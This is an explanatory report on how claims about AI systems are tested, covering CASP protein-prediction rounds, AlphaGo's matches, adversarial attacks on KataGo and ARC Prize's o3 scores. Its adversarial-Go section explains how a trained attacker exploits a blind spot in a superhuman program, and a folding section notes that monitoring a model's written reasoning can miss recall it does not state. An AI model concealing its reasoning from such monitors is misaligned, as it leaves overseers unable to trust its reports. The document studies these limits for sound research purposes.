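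The results from these rounds also address the old worry that experts had helped AlphaFold 2, because they show that its accuracy on single proteins did not depend on DeepMind's staff. Yang-Server, an automatic server, combined AlphaFold programs with a careful search for related sequences. ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold 2, had the same median score as the server for AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor, but did much worse on a few targets.

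*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants did not miss the overall fold of any target, and calls fold prediction for single domains "nearly solved". The organisers think errors in the experimental structures have stopped scores from rising further. That is plausible, but they infer this limit largely from the plateau itself, which would also occur if the programs had stopped improving for some other reason.

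No group scored 90 or higher on 21 evaluation units, and 18 of those units came from targets with at least 500 amino acids. Either programs still have room to improve on large proteins, or laboratories' structures of large proteins are less exact.

### Complexes and RNA

CASP15's organisers report a huge increase in accuracy on complexes of several proteins, after little progress in CASP14. They attribute the increase directly to entrants' use of AlphaFold's methods. They measure accuracy with a score for the contacts between chains, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing contacts and invented ones. If two chains touch at 50 points and a model predicts 40 contacts, of which 36 are real, it has found 72 per cent of the real contacts, and 90 per cent of its predictions are right. The score is the harmonic mean of these two figures, 2 × 0.72 × 0.90 / (0.72 + 0.90) = 0.8.

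In 2024 the best models for each complex scored about 0.8 on average, a little higher than in 2022, though the targets may have been slightly easier. But *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the independent assessors' paper, reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy.

Antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard to predict. An antibody and a virus protein have not evolved together, so programs cannot use matching changes in their sequences to work out where they touch. One group, kozakovvajda, did unusually well by combining AlphaFold with an older docking method, which uses physics to try out ways of fitting two molecules together. It still scored poorly on three of the eight targets.

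Before CASP16, the organisers had always told entrants how many copies of each chain a complex contained, which a biologist may not know at the start of a real project. In CASP16 they withheld the number at first. For about 70 per cent of the targets, many groups still worked it out, usually from related complexes.

RNA is a chain molecule that folds, like a protein. CASP15 introduced RNA with 12 targets, and CASP16, in 2024, had 42. When there was no related structure to copy, almost all the CASP16 models were poor, and the best deep learning methods did no better than traditional ones. The strongest entrant, Vfold, combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold 3. The organisers mainly attribute the poor results to programs having far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to learn from.

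The blind procedure that confirmed DeepMind's claim about single proteins contradicted some researchers' further claim that deep learning had solved nucleic acid structures (RNA and DNA). CASP (2026) compares that claim with the results of CASP16 and a later contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. In both contests, deep learning was usually no better than classical methods, and both approaches failed badly when no related structures were available.

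### When new targets resemble old ones

Many drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, so chemists want to know exactly where and how a candidate drug attaches. In 2024, CASP obtained unpublished data on such attachments from drug companies for the first time. Hoffmann-La Roche supplied 208 complexes of small molecules with three proteins, and Idorsia supplied 20 with a protein from the Covid-19 virus.

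The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 themselves as a control, and it beat every entrant. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, but some very poor predictions raised the mean to nearly 2 ångströms. Error was measured as the root mean square distance between the predicted and actual atoms, which gives extra weight to large errors. Specialists usually count anything under 2.5 ångströms as a success. The organisers doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would accept this, and think 1 ångström is more realistic. Roughly half of AlphaFold 3's predictions met that stricter standard.

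These tests were blind, but the organisers call the targets relatively easy. The proteins were well-known drug targets, and public databases already held structures of some of them with other molecules attached. In many cases the databases also held fragments resembling the new compounds. Only one target came from a search for new classes of compound. One group placed its molecule accurately, which is encouraging, but one case is too few to estimate a success rate.

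A retrospective study can cover this gap because it can use many more cases and sort them by how closely they resemble the training data. The *Runs N' Poses* study of 2025 did this for small molecules and found that accuracy falls as targets become less like the structures the programs were trained on. The CASP organisers cite a benchmark in which performance "degrades dramatically for novel complexes".

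Such a study gives up some protection against contamination, but contamination would normally raise scores, so leaked answers can't explain poor results on unfamiliar cases. Retrospective tests are therefore more convincing as evidence of weakness than of strength. For a chemist, the blind CASP16 result is a fair guide to how well the programs will perform when refining a known type of drug, but it is probably too optimistic for a new type.

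CASP16 also asked entrants to predict how tightly each molecule would bind, and they did much worse at this. The organisers report a Kendall's tau of 0.42. This measure takes every pair of compounds and subtracts the share ranked in the wrong order from the share ranked in the right order. Ignoring ties, 0.42 means that about 71 per cent of pairs were in the right order, when guessing would give 50 per cent. In a second round the organisers gave entrants the experimental structures, which show where each molecule sits, but the predictions did not improve.

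Resemblance to known structures also complicated the results in another category, molecules such as proteins that switch between several shapes. Of ten such targets, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one had a high-accuracy model of a previously unknown shape. Even for that target, a similar shape from a distant relative was already public. Researchers disagree about whether the programs can predict a second shape without something similar in their training data.

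### CASP17

For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers looked for targets that current programs would fail to model well. They asked laboratories for antibody complexes, RNA, very large proteins and proteins with few known relatives, and told them that anything AlphaFold 3 could already model well was probably not worth sending. Average scores will be hard to compare with those from 2024, because a lower average could mean only that the targets were harder.

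By the middle of the season, 195 expert groups and 74 automatic servers had registered. Entrants could submit predictions until September, and CASP planned to publish the assessments the day before its conference opened in Rome on 30 November.

A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin was quick to announce its results. It came first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes (such as antibodies bound to their targets), according to the Xinhua news agency's report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and chooses among their models.

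Xinhua got its information from the supercomputing centre, which was part of the winning team, and reported rankings without accuracy scores. The rankings come from a blind test, so they are much better evidence than a company's own comparison. But a group can come first on antibody complexes and get many of them wrong, as the 2024 results show. The rankings therefore don't show whether the field has got past the CASP16 plateau.

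### Do language models fold proteins from memory?

By late 2026, some people were saying that general-purpose language models had overtaken specialised programs such as AlphaFold. These claims became more common after announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. A third-party benchmark had also found that such models beat the best automatic methods of the early CASP rounds under the same conditions. But the targets from those rounds have been public for decades, so the models could have learned about them in training.

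*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), released through Google Research, used the more recent CASP16 targets. It tested 12 coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agent had a fixed amount of time to turn a sequence into a full structure, and none could use another neural network such as AlphaFold. The agents could search databases of sequences and structures in the open-book version but not in the closed-book version.

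| Best agent (Anthropic's Fable 5.2) | Average GDT_TS |
|---|---|
| Open-book | 56.9 |
| Closed-book | 24.1 |

The best agent did poorly without the databases and moderately well with them, averaging a little over the 50 points that usually indicate a correct fold. The agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold 3 when a close template existed, but averaged less than half its score when a search found no template. They were also bad at judging their own work. Using standard energy calculations to choose between two attempts by the same agent identified the better one barely more often than chance.

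CASP16's answers had been public for at least a year, so this was a retrospective test and contamination was possible. The closed-book score suggests that contamination did not help much, because an agent that had memorised the structures could have written them out without a database and scored far above 24. The agents seem to have relied on finding a related structure and adapting it, as human modellers did for decades before AlphaFold. Zheng's conclusion that people had "totally underestimated" coding agents is fair with regard to what they can do with ordinary software, but the results do not support the claim that they have overtaken AlphaFold.

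Some months before the debate, Jonathan Ouyang looked for memorisation more directly. Ouyang asked Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, to fold proteins as a human expert would, and monitored its written reasoning for signs of recall. Ouyang published the conclusion on 6 December 2026 in a post titled *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*. Monitoring can catch a model that recognises a protein and writes down what it remembers about it, but may miss one that draws on memory without mentioning it.

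"Recall" can also mean more than one thing. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (2026), Xinming Tu gave models the start of a little-studied bacterial protein and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could predict it, but they failed when Tu shuffled the protein's amino acids. Other companies' models showed no sign of this ability. Tu infers that Anthropic had trained its latest models on large numbers of protein sequences.

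Tu then tested the Claude models on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training cut-off. None had an earlier relative that matched half or more of its sequence, yet the models could predict them. If the cut-off date is right, the models cannot have memorized these sequences. They had presumably learned patterns that many proteins share, and more distant relatives may have helped.

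This suggests that a choice between recall and reasoning is too simple, although Tu tested sequences, not three-dimensional shapes. A better test of folding would give the models CASP's new sequences during the prediction season, when no model could have been trained on the structures.

### What prospective tests cost

The first drawback of these tests is that they are slow. CASP runs every two years, and in 2026 about seven months passed between the first targets in late April and the results in late November. AI companies release new models much faster. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 while CASP16 was under way, and Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5.1 with version 5.2 by the time Ouyang wrote up the test of 5.1.

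Other fields get their answers sooner. Forecasters can check a three-day prediction of a hurricane's position after three days, and a single storm allows many such checks. The US National Hurricane Center does this, and its verification for the 2025 season covered Google DeepMind's forecasts. Protein researchers can't get answers as quickly because each one requires a separate experiment.

Another drawback of blind assessment is the small number of cases. CASP's *Questions and Answers* gives 50 to 100 as the planned number of targets for a typical 13-week season, and the organisers then divide these among several categories. The kozakovvajda group avoided poor scores on five of the eight antibody targets in CASP16. If those eight were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 25 to 91 per cent. The organisers found no difference in accuracy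 between membrane proteins and others, but they had only 15 membrane units from three rounds. A retrospective study can use hundreds or thousands of cases and would settle such questions more easily if contamination were not a problem.

Blind assessment also needs someone to supply the correct answers. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries, 23 of them in the United States, offered 103 structures for CASP16. The groups had to share unfinished work and delay their own announcements. In return, they got a chance to co-author a paper, and some got help with their structures. A structure can serve as a blind target only once, because developers can train on it after it becomes public.

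OpenBind, a British-backed project, aims within five years to produce 500,000 structures of proteins with small molecules attached. In August 2026 it released 717 of them for evaluating programs, as Colbert (2026) reports in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*. The new structures will be useful for both training and testing, but a prospective test would require OpenBind to withhold some of them until programs had made their predictions.

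Finally, the tester needs money. D3R, which ran community tests of small-molecule predictions for some years, is no longer active, and CASP nearly ended too. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant that CASP had long relied on ran out in 2025. That July, boboviz (2025), a user of a protein-modelling message board, passed on a report from the news site STAT that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to CASP. Moult had told STAT that the gift would cover about 12 months, and nobody disclosed the amount.

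CASP17 went ahead, and its website still lists an NIH institute as its sponsor, though that notice may date from earlier rounds. DeepMind, which entered CASP in 2020, was helping to fund it in 2025, and DeepMind's John Jumper now sits on its scientific advisory board.

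## What did the match against Lee Sedol prove, given that DeepMind staged it?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other and can capture the other's stones by surrounding them. Go has far more possible positions than chess, so brute-force search works badly. Before 2015, the best programs played like good amateurs and had beaten top professionals only with a head start of four or five stones.

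AlphaGo combined search with neural networks. DeepMind trained the networks to predict strong players' moves in 160,000 online games, then improved them by having the program play copies of itself. During a game, the networks picked out promising moves and estimated who was likely to win, so the program had to search only a tiny share of the possible continuations.

### A private match in London

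DeepMind first tried AlphaGo against a professional in October 2015, in an unannounced match at its London headquarters. The opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, who was ranked 2-dan on the professional scale of 1 to 9. AlphaGo won all five formal games, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, together with a paper in *Nature*. The paper also reported five informal games at a faster pace, of which AlphaGo won only three. DeepMind deserves credit for including them, because the combined score of 8–2 looks less decisive than 5–0.

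Toby Manning, who came from outside DeepMind, refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui and wrote about it for the British Go Journal. The game records are also public in the British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui*. Manning could confirm who won each game, but he couldn't ensure that DeepMind would announce the result. If Fan had won, DeepMind could have kept quiet and tried again a few months later.

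Most doubts at the time were about Fan's strength. He was ranked 633rd in the world, and experts who studied the games found mistakes in AlphaGo's play, especially in how it handled the whole board. Lee Sedol, a Korean 9-dan with 18 international titles, judged that the program had reached the top amateur level and that he could give it a head start of one or two stones.

On 22 February, Google DeepMind (2016) announced the terms of a public match against Lee, along with comments from other professionals. Those who made a prediction expected Lee to win, including Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and Lee Changho, another Korean 9-dan. Kang Dongyoon expected AlphaGo to take some games but lose the match, though he said he would have feared the result in Lee's place. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, thought Lee would win easily if AlphaGo still played as it had in October,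 but nobody outside DeepMind knew how much it had improved. In its notes for the press, DeepMind put its own chances at 50:50.

### Who ran the match in Seoul

AlphaGo and Lee played five games without a handicap at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Under the Chinese rules they used, White received 7.5 points, called komi, to compensate for Black moving first. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. The prize for winning the match was $1 million, which DeepMind promised to give to charities and Go organisations if AlphaGo won. Lee received $150,000 for playing and $20,000 for each game he won.

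DeepMind made the claim and also did most of what an external tester would have done. It put its name on the event, chose the opponent, offered the prize and broadcast the games on its own YouTube channel. It could also wait to issue its challenge until it thought AlphaGo was ready. Lee was a strong opponent but not the hardest available, because Ke Jie had been ranked first in the world since late 2014.

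The Korea Baduk Association, which promotes Go ("baduk" in Korean) in Korea and supports its leading players, publicly backed the match. Its vice chairman, Park Chimoon, said in the match announcement that he hoped Lee would win. Some of the professionals' comments came through the association, and DeepMind expected it to take questions from reporters. After the match, the association awarded AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan rank. It acted as a supporter and host federation, and there is no sign that it examined the program.

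DeepMind did not name a referee in its announcement, nor did the British Go Association in its report of the Seoul games, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Whoever refereed had few decisions to make, because all five games ended by resignation and nobody had to count the points. It is also unclear who set the rules. DeepMind's press team expected reporters to ask whether the company had devised them to favour AlphaGo, but left the answer blank in its notes.

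Aja Huang, a DeepMind employee and strong amateur player, sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones. The program ran on Google's servers in the United States, so the people in the room could not see what was choosing the moves. Reports differ on how much hardware it used, giving either 1,202 or 1,920 ordinary processors, plus many graphics chips.

### What took the place of an outside organiser

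Lee was a national hero in Korea and had strong reasons to win, with $1 million and his reputation at stake. An assessor who badly wanted one side to lose would be a problem in a protein-prediction test, but a Go match needs such a person because the opponent sets the tasks. Each of Lee's moves gave AlphaGo a new position to deal with, and DeepMind could not steer him towards easy ones. AlphaGo could not have memorised the right replies, because the positions after the opening had never occurred before.

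The rules of Go decided who had won, so nobody at DeepMind could interpret a lost position as a partial success or pick a formula that made the result look better. DeepMind had also announced the dates in advance and broadcast the games live, so it could not hide a defeat as it could have in London. Nearly 100,000 people were watching the YouTube stream at the peak of the first game, and television channels in Asia also carried the match.

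Professionals commented on every move, which was a useful check on the quality of play but an unreliable guide to the score. The British Go Association's report says that AlphaGo's 37th move in game 2 "would never be played by a human player", but it turned out to be strong. The commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead in that game, while AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances rose steadily through the second half. The score was hard to judge partly because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by one and a half points over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20. The moves that achieve this can look like small mistakes to a human expert.

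AlphaGo won the first three games, and with them the match. Lee began game 1 with an unusual move to test the program, then played more cautiously in game 2. In game 3 he attacked, which Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan commentating in English, considered his true style. Lee said that he had underestimated the program in the first game, missed chances in the second and felt too much pressure in the third. DeepMind's staff could look up hundreds of Lee's professional games, whereas he had only the October games, played by a weaker version of AlphaGo.

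Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) records that the two sides had agreed to play all five games whatever the score. Without that agreement, the match would have ended after game 3, with AlphaGo ahead 3–0. In game 4, AlphaGo built up a large area in the centre of the board, and Lee broke it open with his 78th move, to which the program had given a tiny probability. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Later, when its estimates showed it was behind, it made several strange moves that lost points, and it resigned after move 180. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the team would have to go back to London to find out why AlphaGo had made so many errors.

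The players were supposed to draw for colours in game 5. Lee had won with White, and at the press conference he asked to play Black because he thought a win with Black would be worth more. Hassabis agreed on the spot. An outside organiser would probably not let a claimant's chief executive change the rules between games, but Lee requested this change and, by his own account, it made his task harder. He lost a very close game, resigning after 280 moves when he was about two and a half points behind.

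### How much a 4–1 score shows

Suppose that AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, so that each had a 50 per cent chance of winning any game. There are 32 equally likely ways for five games to turn out. AlphaGo wins four in five of them and all five in one, so an equal player would do at least as well as AlphaGo did 6 times in 32, or 18.75 per cent of the time. By the usual standards of statistics, that is too often to rule out luck. The same calculation for other levels of strength gives these results:

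| AlphaGo's true chance of winning a game | Chance of winning at least four of five |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 18.75% |
| 65% | 43% |
| 80% | 74% |

The match was therefore very strong evidence against the idea that Lee was much better than AlphaGo, which many professionals had believed in February, but only moderate evidence that AlphaGo was better. If AlphaGo had an 80 per cent chance of winning each game, a 4–1 score would be 64 times as likely as if its chance were 20 per cent, but only 2.6 times as likely as if its chance were 50 per cent.

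The probability that AlphaGo was the stronger player depends on what one believed before the match. A common neutral starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every value of AlphaGo's chance of winning a game, *p*, from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After four wins and a loss, the plausibility of each value is proportional to *p*⁴(1 − *p*). The probability that AlphaGo was stronger, meaning that *p* is above one half, is then 57/64, or about 89 per cent. The central 95 per cent of the distribution is very wide, running from about 36 to 96 per cent.

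Someone who had agreed with the professionals would have ended up less sure that AlphaGo was stronger. If their beliefs before the match were those of a person who had started with the uniform prior and then seen AlphaGo lose three games to Lee, they would have put the chance that AlphaGo was stronger at about 6 per cent. Adding the match's four wins and one loss to those three hypothetical losses would have raised it to exactly 50 per cent.

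These calculations assume that the games were independent and that neither player changed during the match, which isn't quite right, because Lee was learning about his opponent and was under growing pressure. After game 4, Song Taegon, a Korean 9-dan, thought Lee could now read AlphaGo better and correctly expected the final game to be much closer. Lee said at the end, "I don't feel that AlphaGo is necessarily better than me", which was defensible on the evidence of five games.

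### More games, and a stronger program

Around the end of 2016 a new version called AlphaGo Master played top professionals online and won 60 games in a row, three of them against Ke Jie. A player no stronger than its opponents would have at most about one chance in a billion billion of doing this. Even a program with a 95 per cent chance of winning each game would win all 60 less than 5 per cent of the time. In May 2017 AlphaGo Master beat Ke 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. It won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but the game was not necessarily close, because the program was not designed to maximize its margin.

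An equal player would win a three-game match 3–0 one time in eight, so the Wuzhen result alone would prove little. It matters because Ke was the top-ranked player in the world and had hours to think. The 60 online games provide a larger sample. Neither result shows that the 2016 version was better than Lee, because both came from AlphaGo Master, which DeepMind estimated to be three stones stronger than that version. DeepMind retired AlphaGo after Wuzhen and never released it, so outsiders could not test the program that had played in Seoul.

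Outsiders could test AlphaGo's successors, because several groups built programs on DeepMind's published methods and made them freely available. One of these, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Another, KataGo, later beat ELF OpenGo and became the strongest Go program that anyone can download. These programs are better evidence than any single match that computers can outplay the best humans at Go, because testing them doesn't depend on DeepMind's servers or its choice of opponent.

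In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone head start. He lost the first badly and won the other two. His win in the second game was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

The terms favoured Shin in other ways too. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing during his turns. His head start was worth about 17 points. He chose an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up, and avoided fights where he could. Before he had played a move in the deciding game, computer estimates put his chance of winning at 99 per cent, but such estimates assume that both sides play about as well as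 the program. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that few people in the Go world had expected him to win the match. Two wins in three games are too few to measure the gap between Shin and KataGo, but the match suggests the gap is not enormous when the program has to play quickly.

### The dispute over Deep Blue

IBM had staged a similar contest in May 1997, when its chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in New York. IBM also built the machine, put up the prize money and controlled the hardware. Kasparov had won an earlier match 4–2 in 1996 but lost this one 3½–2½. Unlike the match in Seoul, the 1997 match ended in an argument about cheating.

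The argument began with game 2. Kasparov offered Deep Blue the chance to win two pawns, expecting a computer to take them. Deep Blue made a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov thought the move too subtle for a machine and alleged that a human grandmaster had intervened. He asked to see the computer's logs, the records of how it had chosen its moves. IBM did not hand them over during the match but later published them online. IBM also refused his request for a rematch.

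Later analysis made the accusation look weak. Taking the pawns would have given Kasparov strong counterplay, so the bishop move was better, and a computer could find it by calculating far enough ahead. Near the end of the same game, Deep Blue made an error that would have let Kasparov force a draw, but he missed the chance and resigned. The error does not suggest expert supervision, though a grandmaster secretly checking the machine's moves might well have missed it too. Kasparov studied the match again for a book, and said in 2016 that he had gained respect for the Deep Blue team and had a lower opinion of both his own play and the machine's.

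The analysis gave less support to the idea that Deep Blue was clearly the better player. Kasparov missed a draw in game 2 and a win in game 5. If he had found both and the other games had gone the same way, he would have won the match 3½ to 2½. Three of the six games were draws, and Deep Blue won two of the other three. An equally strong player would do at least that well half the time.

DeepMind could have faced the same accusation of hidden human help, since AlphaGo ran on distant servers and an employee placed its stones. The accusation would have been less plausible, mainly because hardly any human could have helped. Chess grandmasters in 1997 still understood some positions much better than computers did, so a person and a machine together could have been stronger than either alone. By the second game in Seoul, professionals were struggling even to tell who was ahead, and a human adviser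 would probably have vetoed move 37. AlphaGo's errors in game 4 also make a hidden expert unlikely, since an expert would have seen that its late moves were throwing away points. The suspicion is now much weaker for both chess and Go, because anyone can run a program at home that beats the best players without help.

### Beating the program with bad moves

A match against a top professional shows how a program handles good play, but not how it responds to moves that no good player would make. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a second program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. Ordinary Go programs learn by playing themselves, but the adversary learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo. It could consult that copy to see how KataGo would reply to any move, which Lee could not do with AlphaGo.

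The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, but worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. After they blocked that trick, a new adversary found a better one. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network misjudges such rings, typically estimating its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until just before it loses the whole ring, sometimes until one move before.

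This adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay any human. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet it plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. A ranking based on ordinary matches would never reveal that a program able to beat world champions loses to one that amateurs can beat.

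People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

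Nobody has been able to attack AlphaGo itself in this way. The closest evidence comes from Timbers and colleagues, a separate group who attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Wang and colleagues report that the Timbers group's attacker won 65 per cent of games when the copy searched 800 positions per move. AlphaGo probably had similar weaknesses, which five games against Lee would have been very unlikely to expose.

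KataGo's developers started to train it on ring positions in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to learn from each other. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition, in case the usual type caused the weakness. New adversaries beat all three, mostly with variants of the ring trick.

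| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, extra training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more extra training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more extra training | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more extra training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI. The rates are an imperfect measure of progress, because the researchers trained a different adversary for each version, some more than others. Searching more positions did help against some attacks. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that one adversary beat the nine-round defender in 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096.

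The likely cause is how these programs learn. Large rings are rare when a program plays against itself, so it gets little practice with them. They also come in many kinds, and training on some does not seem to teach the program the general idea, which human beginners pick up easily.

A more recent attempt adds transformer layers to the older type of network so that the program can connect distant parts of the board. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that this cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. They measured this on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had already published, so they were testing against a known attack. KataGo's extra training had looked even better against a known attack, since the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023. But after the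 adversary trained further against KataGo's defended networks, it won 47 per cent of its games against the same version, even though KataGo was now searching 128 times as many positions per move.

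## What did ARC Prize verify about OpenAI's o3, and what did it leave unchecked?

In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a version of OpenAI's o3 model had solved most of an unpublished set of visual puzzles. The puzzles belong to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By that definition, a program that plays excellent chess after millions of practice games has shown a lot of skill but not necessarily much intelligence. Each ARC puzzle therefore has a different rule, which the solver must work out from only a few examples.

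*ARCLE* (2024), a paper about training programs on ARC, gives the usual format as two to five pairs of coloured grids and one extra grid. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to the extra grid. In this made-up example, B is a blue square, R is red, G is green and the dots are empty:

```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test

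B . .      . . B       R . .      . . R       . B .
. . .  ->  . . .       G R .  ->  . R G       . . R  ->  ?
. . .      . . .       . . .      . . .       G . .
```

The first demonstration fits several rules. The blue square may have slid to the right-hand edge, or the whole grid may have turned a quarter clockwise, or the rule may be to swap left and right as in a mirror. The second demonstration leaves only the mirror. Sliding would have kept the green square to the left of the red one in the middle row, and turning would have put two coloured squares in the top row. The answer to the test is therefore:

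```
. B .
R . .
. . G
```

A response counts only if every square is right. Real puzzles are usually larger than this and have less obvious rules. In one that o3 failed, the solver must draw a line between single blue squares and color any rectangle it crosses blue. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, found it reassuring that he could still solve this puzzle.

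### Who can see which puzzles

The version of the test that o3 took is now called ARC-AGI-1. It has four sets of tasks:

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | Anyone; these are the easiest |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Anyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | ARC Prize, and the servers of companies whose models it tests |
| Private evaluation | 100 | A very small number of trusted people |

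The private set has the best protection. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes a public contest in which entrants submitted their programs to Kaggle, which ran them on the private tasks with one graphics chip, a 12-hour limit and no internet connection. A closed model such as o3 can't enter, because OpenAI keeps it on its own servers. To test o3 on the private set, either ARC Prize would have to send the tasks to OpenAI, or OpenAI would have to hand over the model.

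ARC Prize created the semi-private set in June 2024. It sends these 100 tasks to companies' servers during testing and accepts a small risk that somebody will keep them. The first scores, in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, show why it wanted a hidden set. The program icecuber, which had won a contest in 2020, solved 39 per cent of the public evaluation tasks but only 17 per cent of the semi-private ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 fell from 21 to 14 per cent. The public solutions were on GitHub and had probably ended up in many models' training data. But ARC Prize also suspected that the public tasks were easier, and it could not separate the two explanations.

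### The December scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two sets of tasks and two amounts of computing:

| Set | Samples per task | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% |
| Public evaluation | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% |

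In both semi-private runs, o3 produced about 56,000 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) per complete attempt at a puzzle. The larger run therefore seems to have involved more attempts, not longer ones, which fits ARC Prize's estimate that it took about 172 times as much computing. The extra attempts raised the score by about 12 percentage points.

ARC Prize compared these scores with the 5 per cent that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had achieved on the semi-private set. The comparison makes o3's improvement look larger than it was, because ARC Prize had tested GPT-4o with very little help. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the research group Redwood Research, scored 43 per cent on the same set by having GPT-4o write and refine many small programs for each puzzle and submitting the most promising ones. By December, a large combination of programs from the Kaggle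 contest could solve 81 per cent of the private set, but those programs had been built for ARC puzzles, whereas o3 was a general-purpose model.

Whether o3 matched human performance depends on which people it is compared with. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post that collects the human results, cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64 per cent on the public evaluation set. Both o3 runs beat that average easily, but the first two people to try the private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent.

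o3 could have seen the semi-private tasks before, because ARC Prize had sent them to OpenAI's servers at least once, when it tested GPT-4o in June. The servers would have received the puzzles without the solutions, but that is weak protection because most people can solve the puzzles themselves. There is no sign, in the scores or elsewhere, that OpenAI kept the tasks. o3 scored 7 points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones in the smaller run and 4 points lower in the larger one, and Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had similar gaps.

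### Three prices for the same test

ARC Prize has estimated the cost of these o3 runs three times. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3 in December 2024, so ARC Prize used another model's price. Willison recorded ARC Prize's first estimate for the smaller public run as $6,677, or $60 per million tokens. He multiplied that total by 172 and guessed that the larger run had cost more than $1.1 million.

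In March 2025 ARC Prize began estimating the cost of the o3 runs from the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which made the estimates about ten times higher. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the next version of the test, therefore lists the 6-sample run at $200 per task and the 1,024-sample run at $20,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to OpenAI's o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens, which lowered the estimates for the semi-private runs to $2,680 and $456,000, or about $27 and $4,560 per task. ARC Prize's table still lists the smaller public run at $66,772, apparently based on the o1-pro price. At $80 per million tokens, that run would cost about $8,900.

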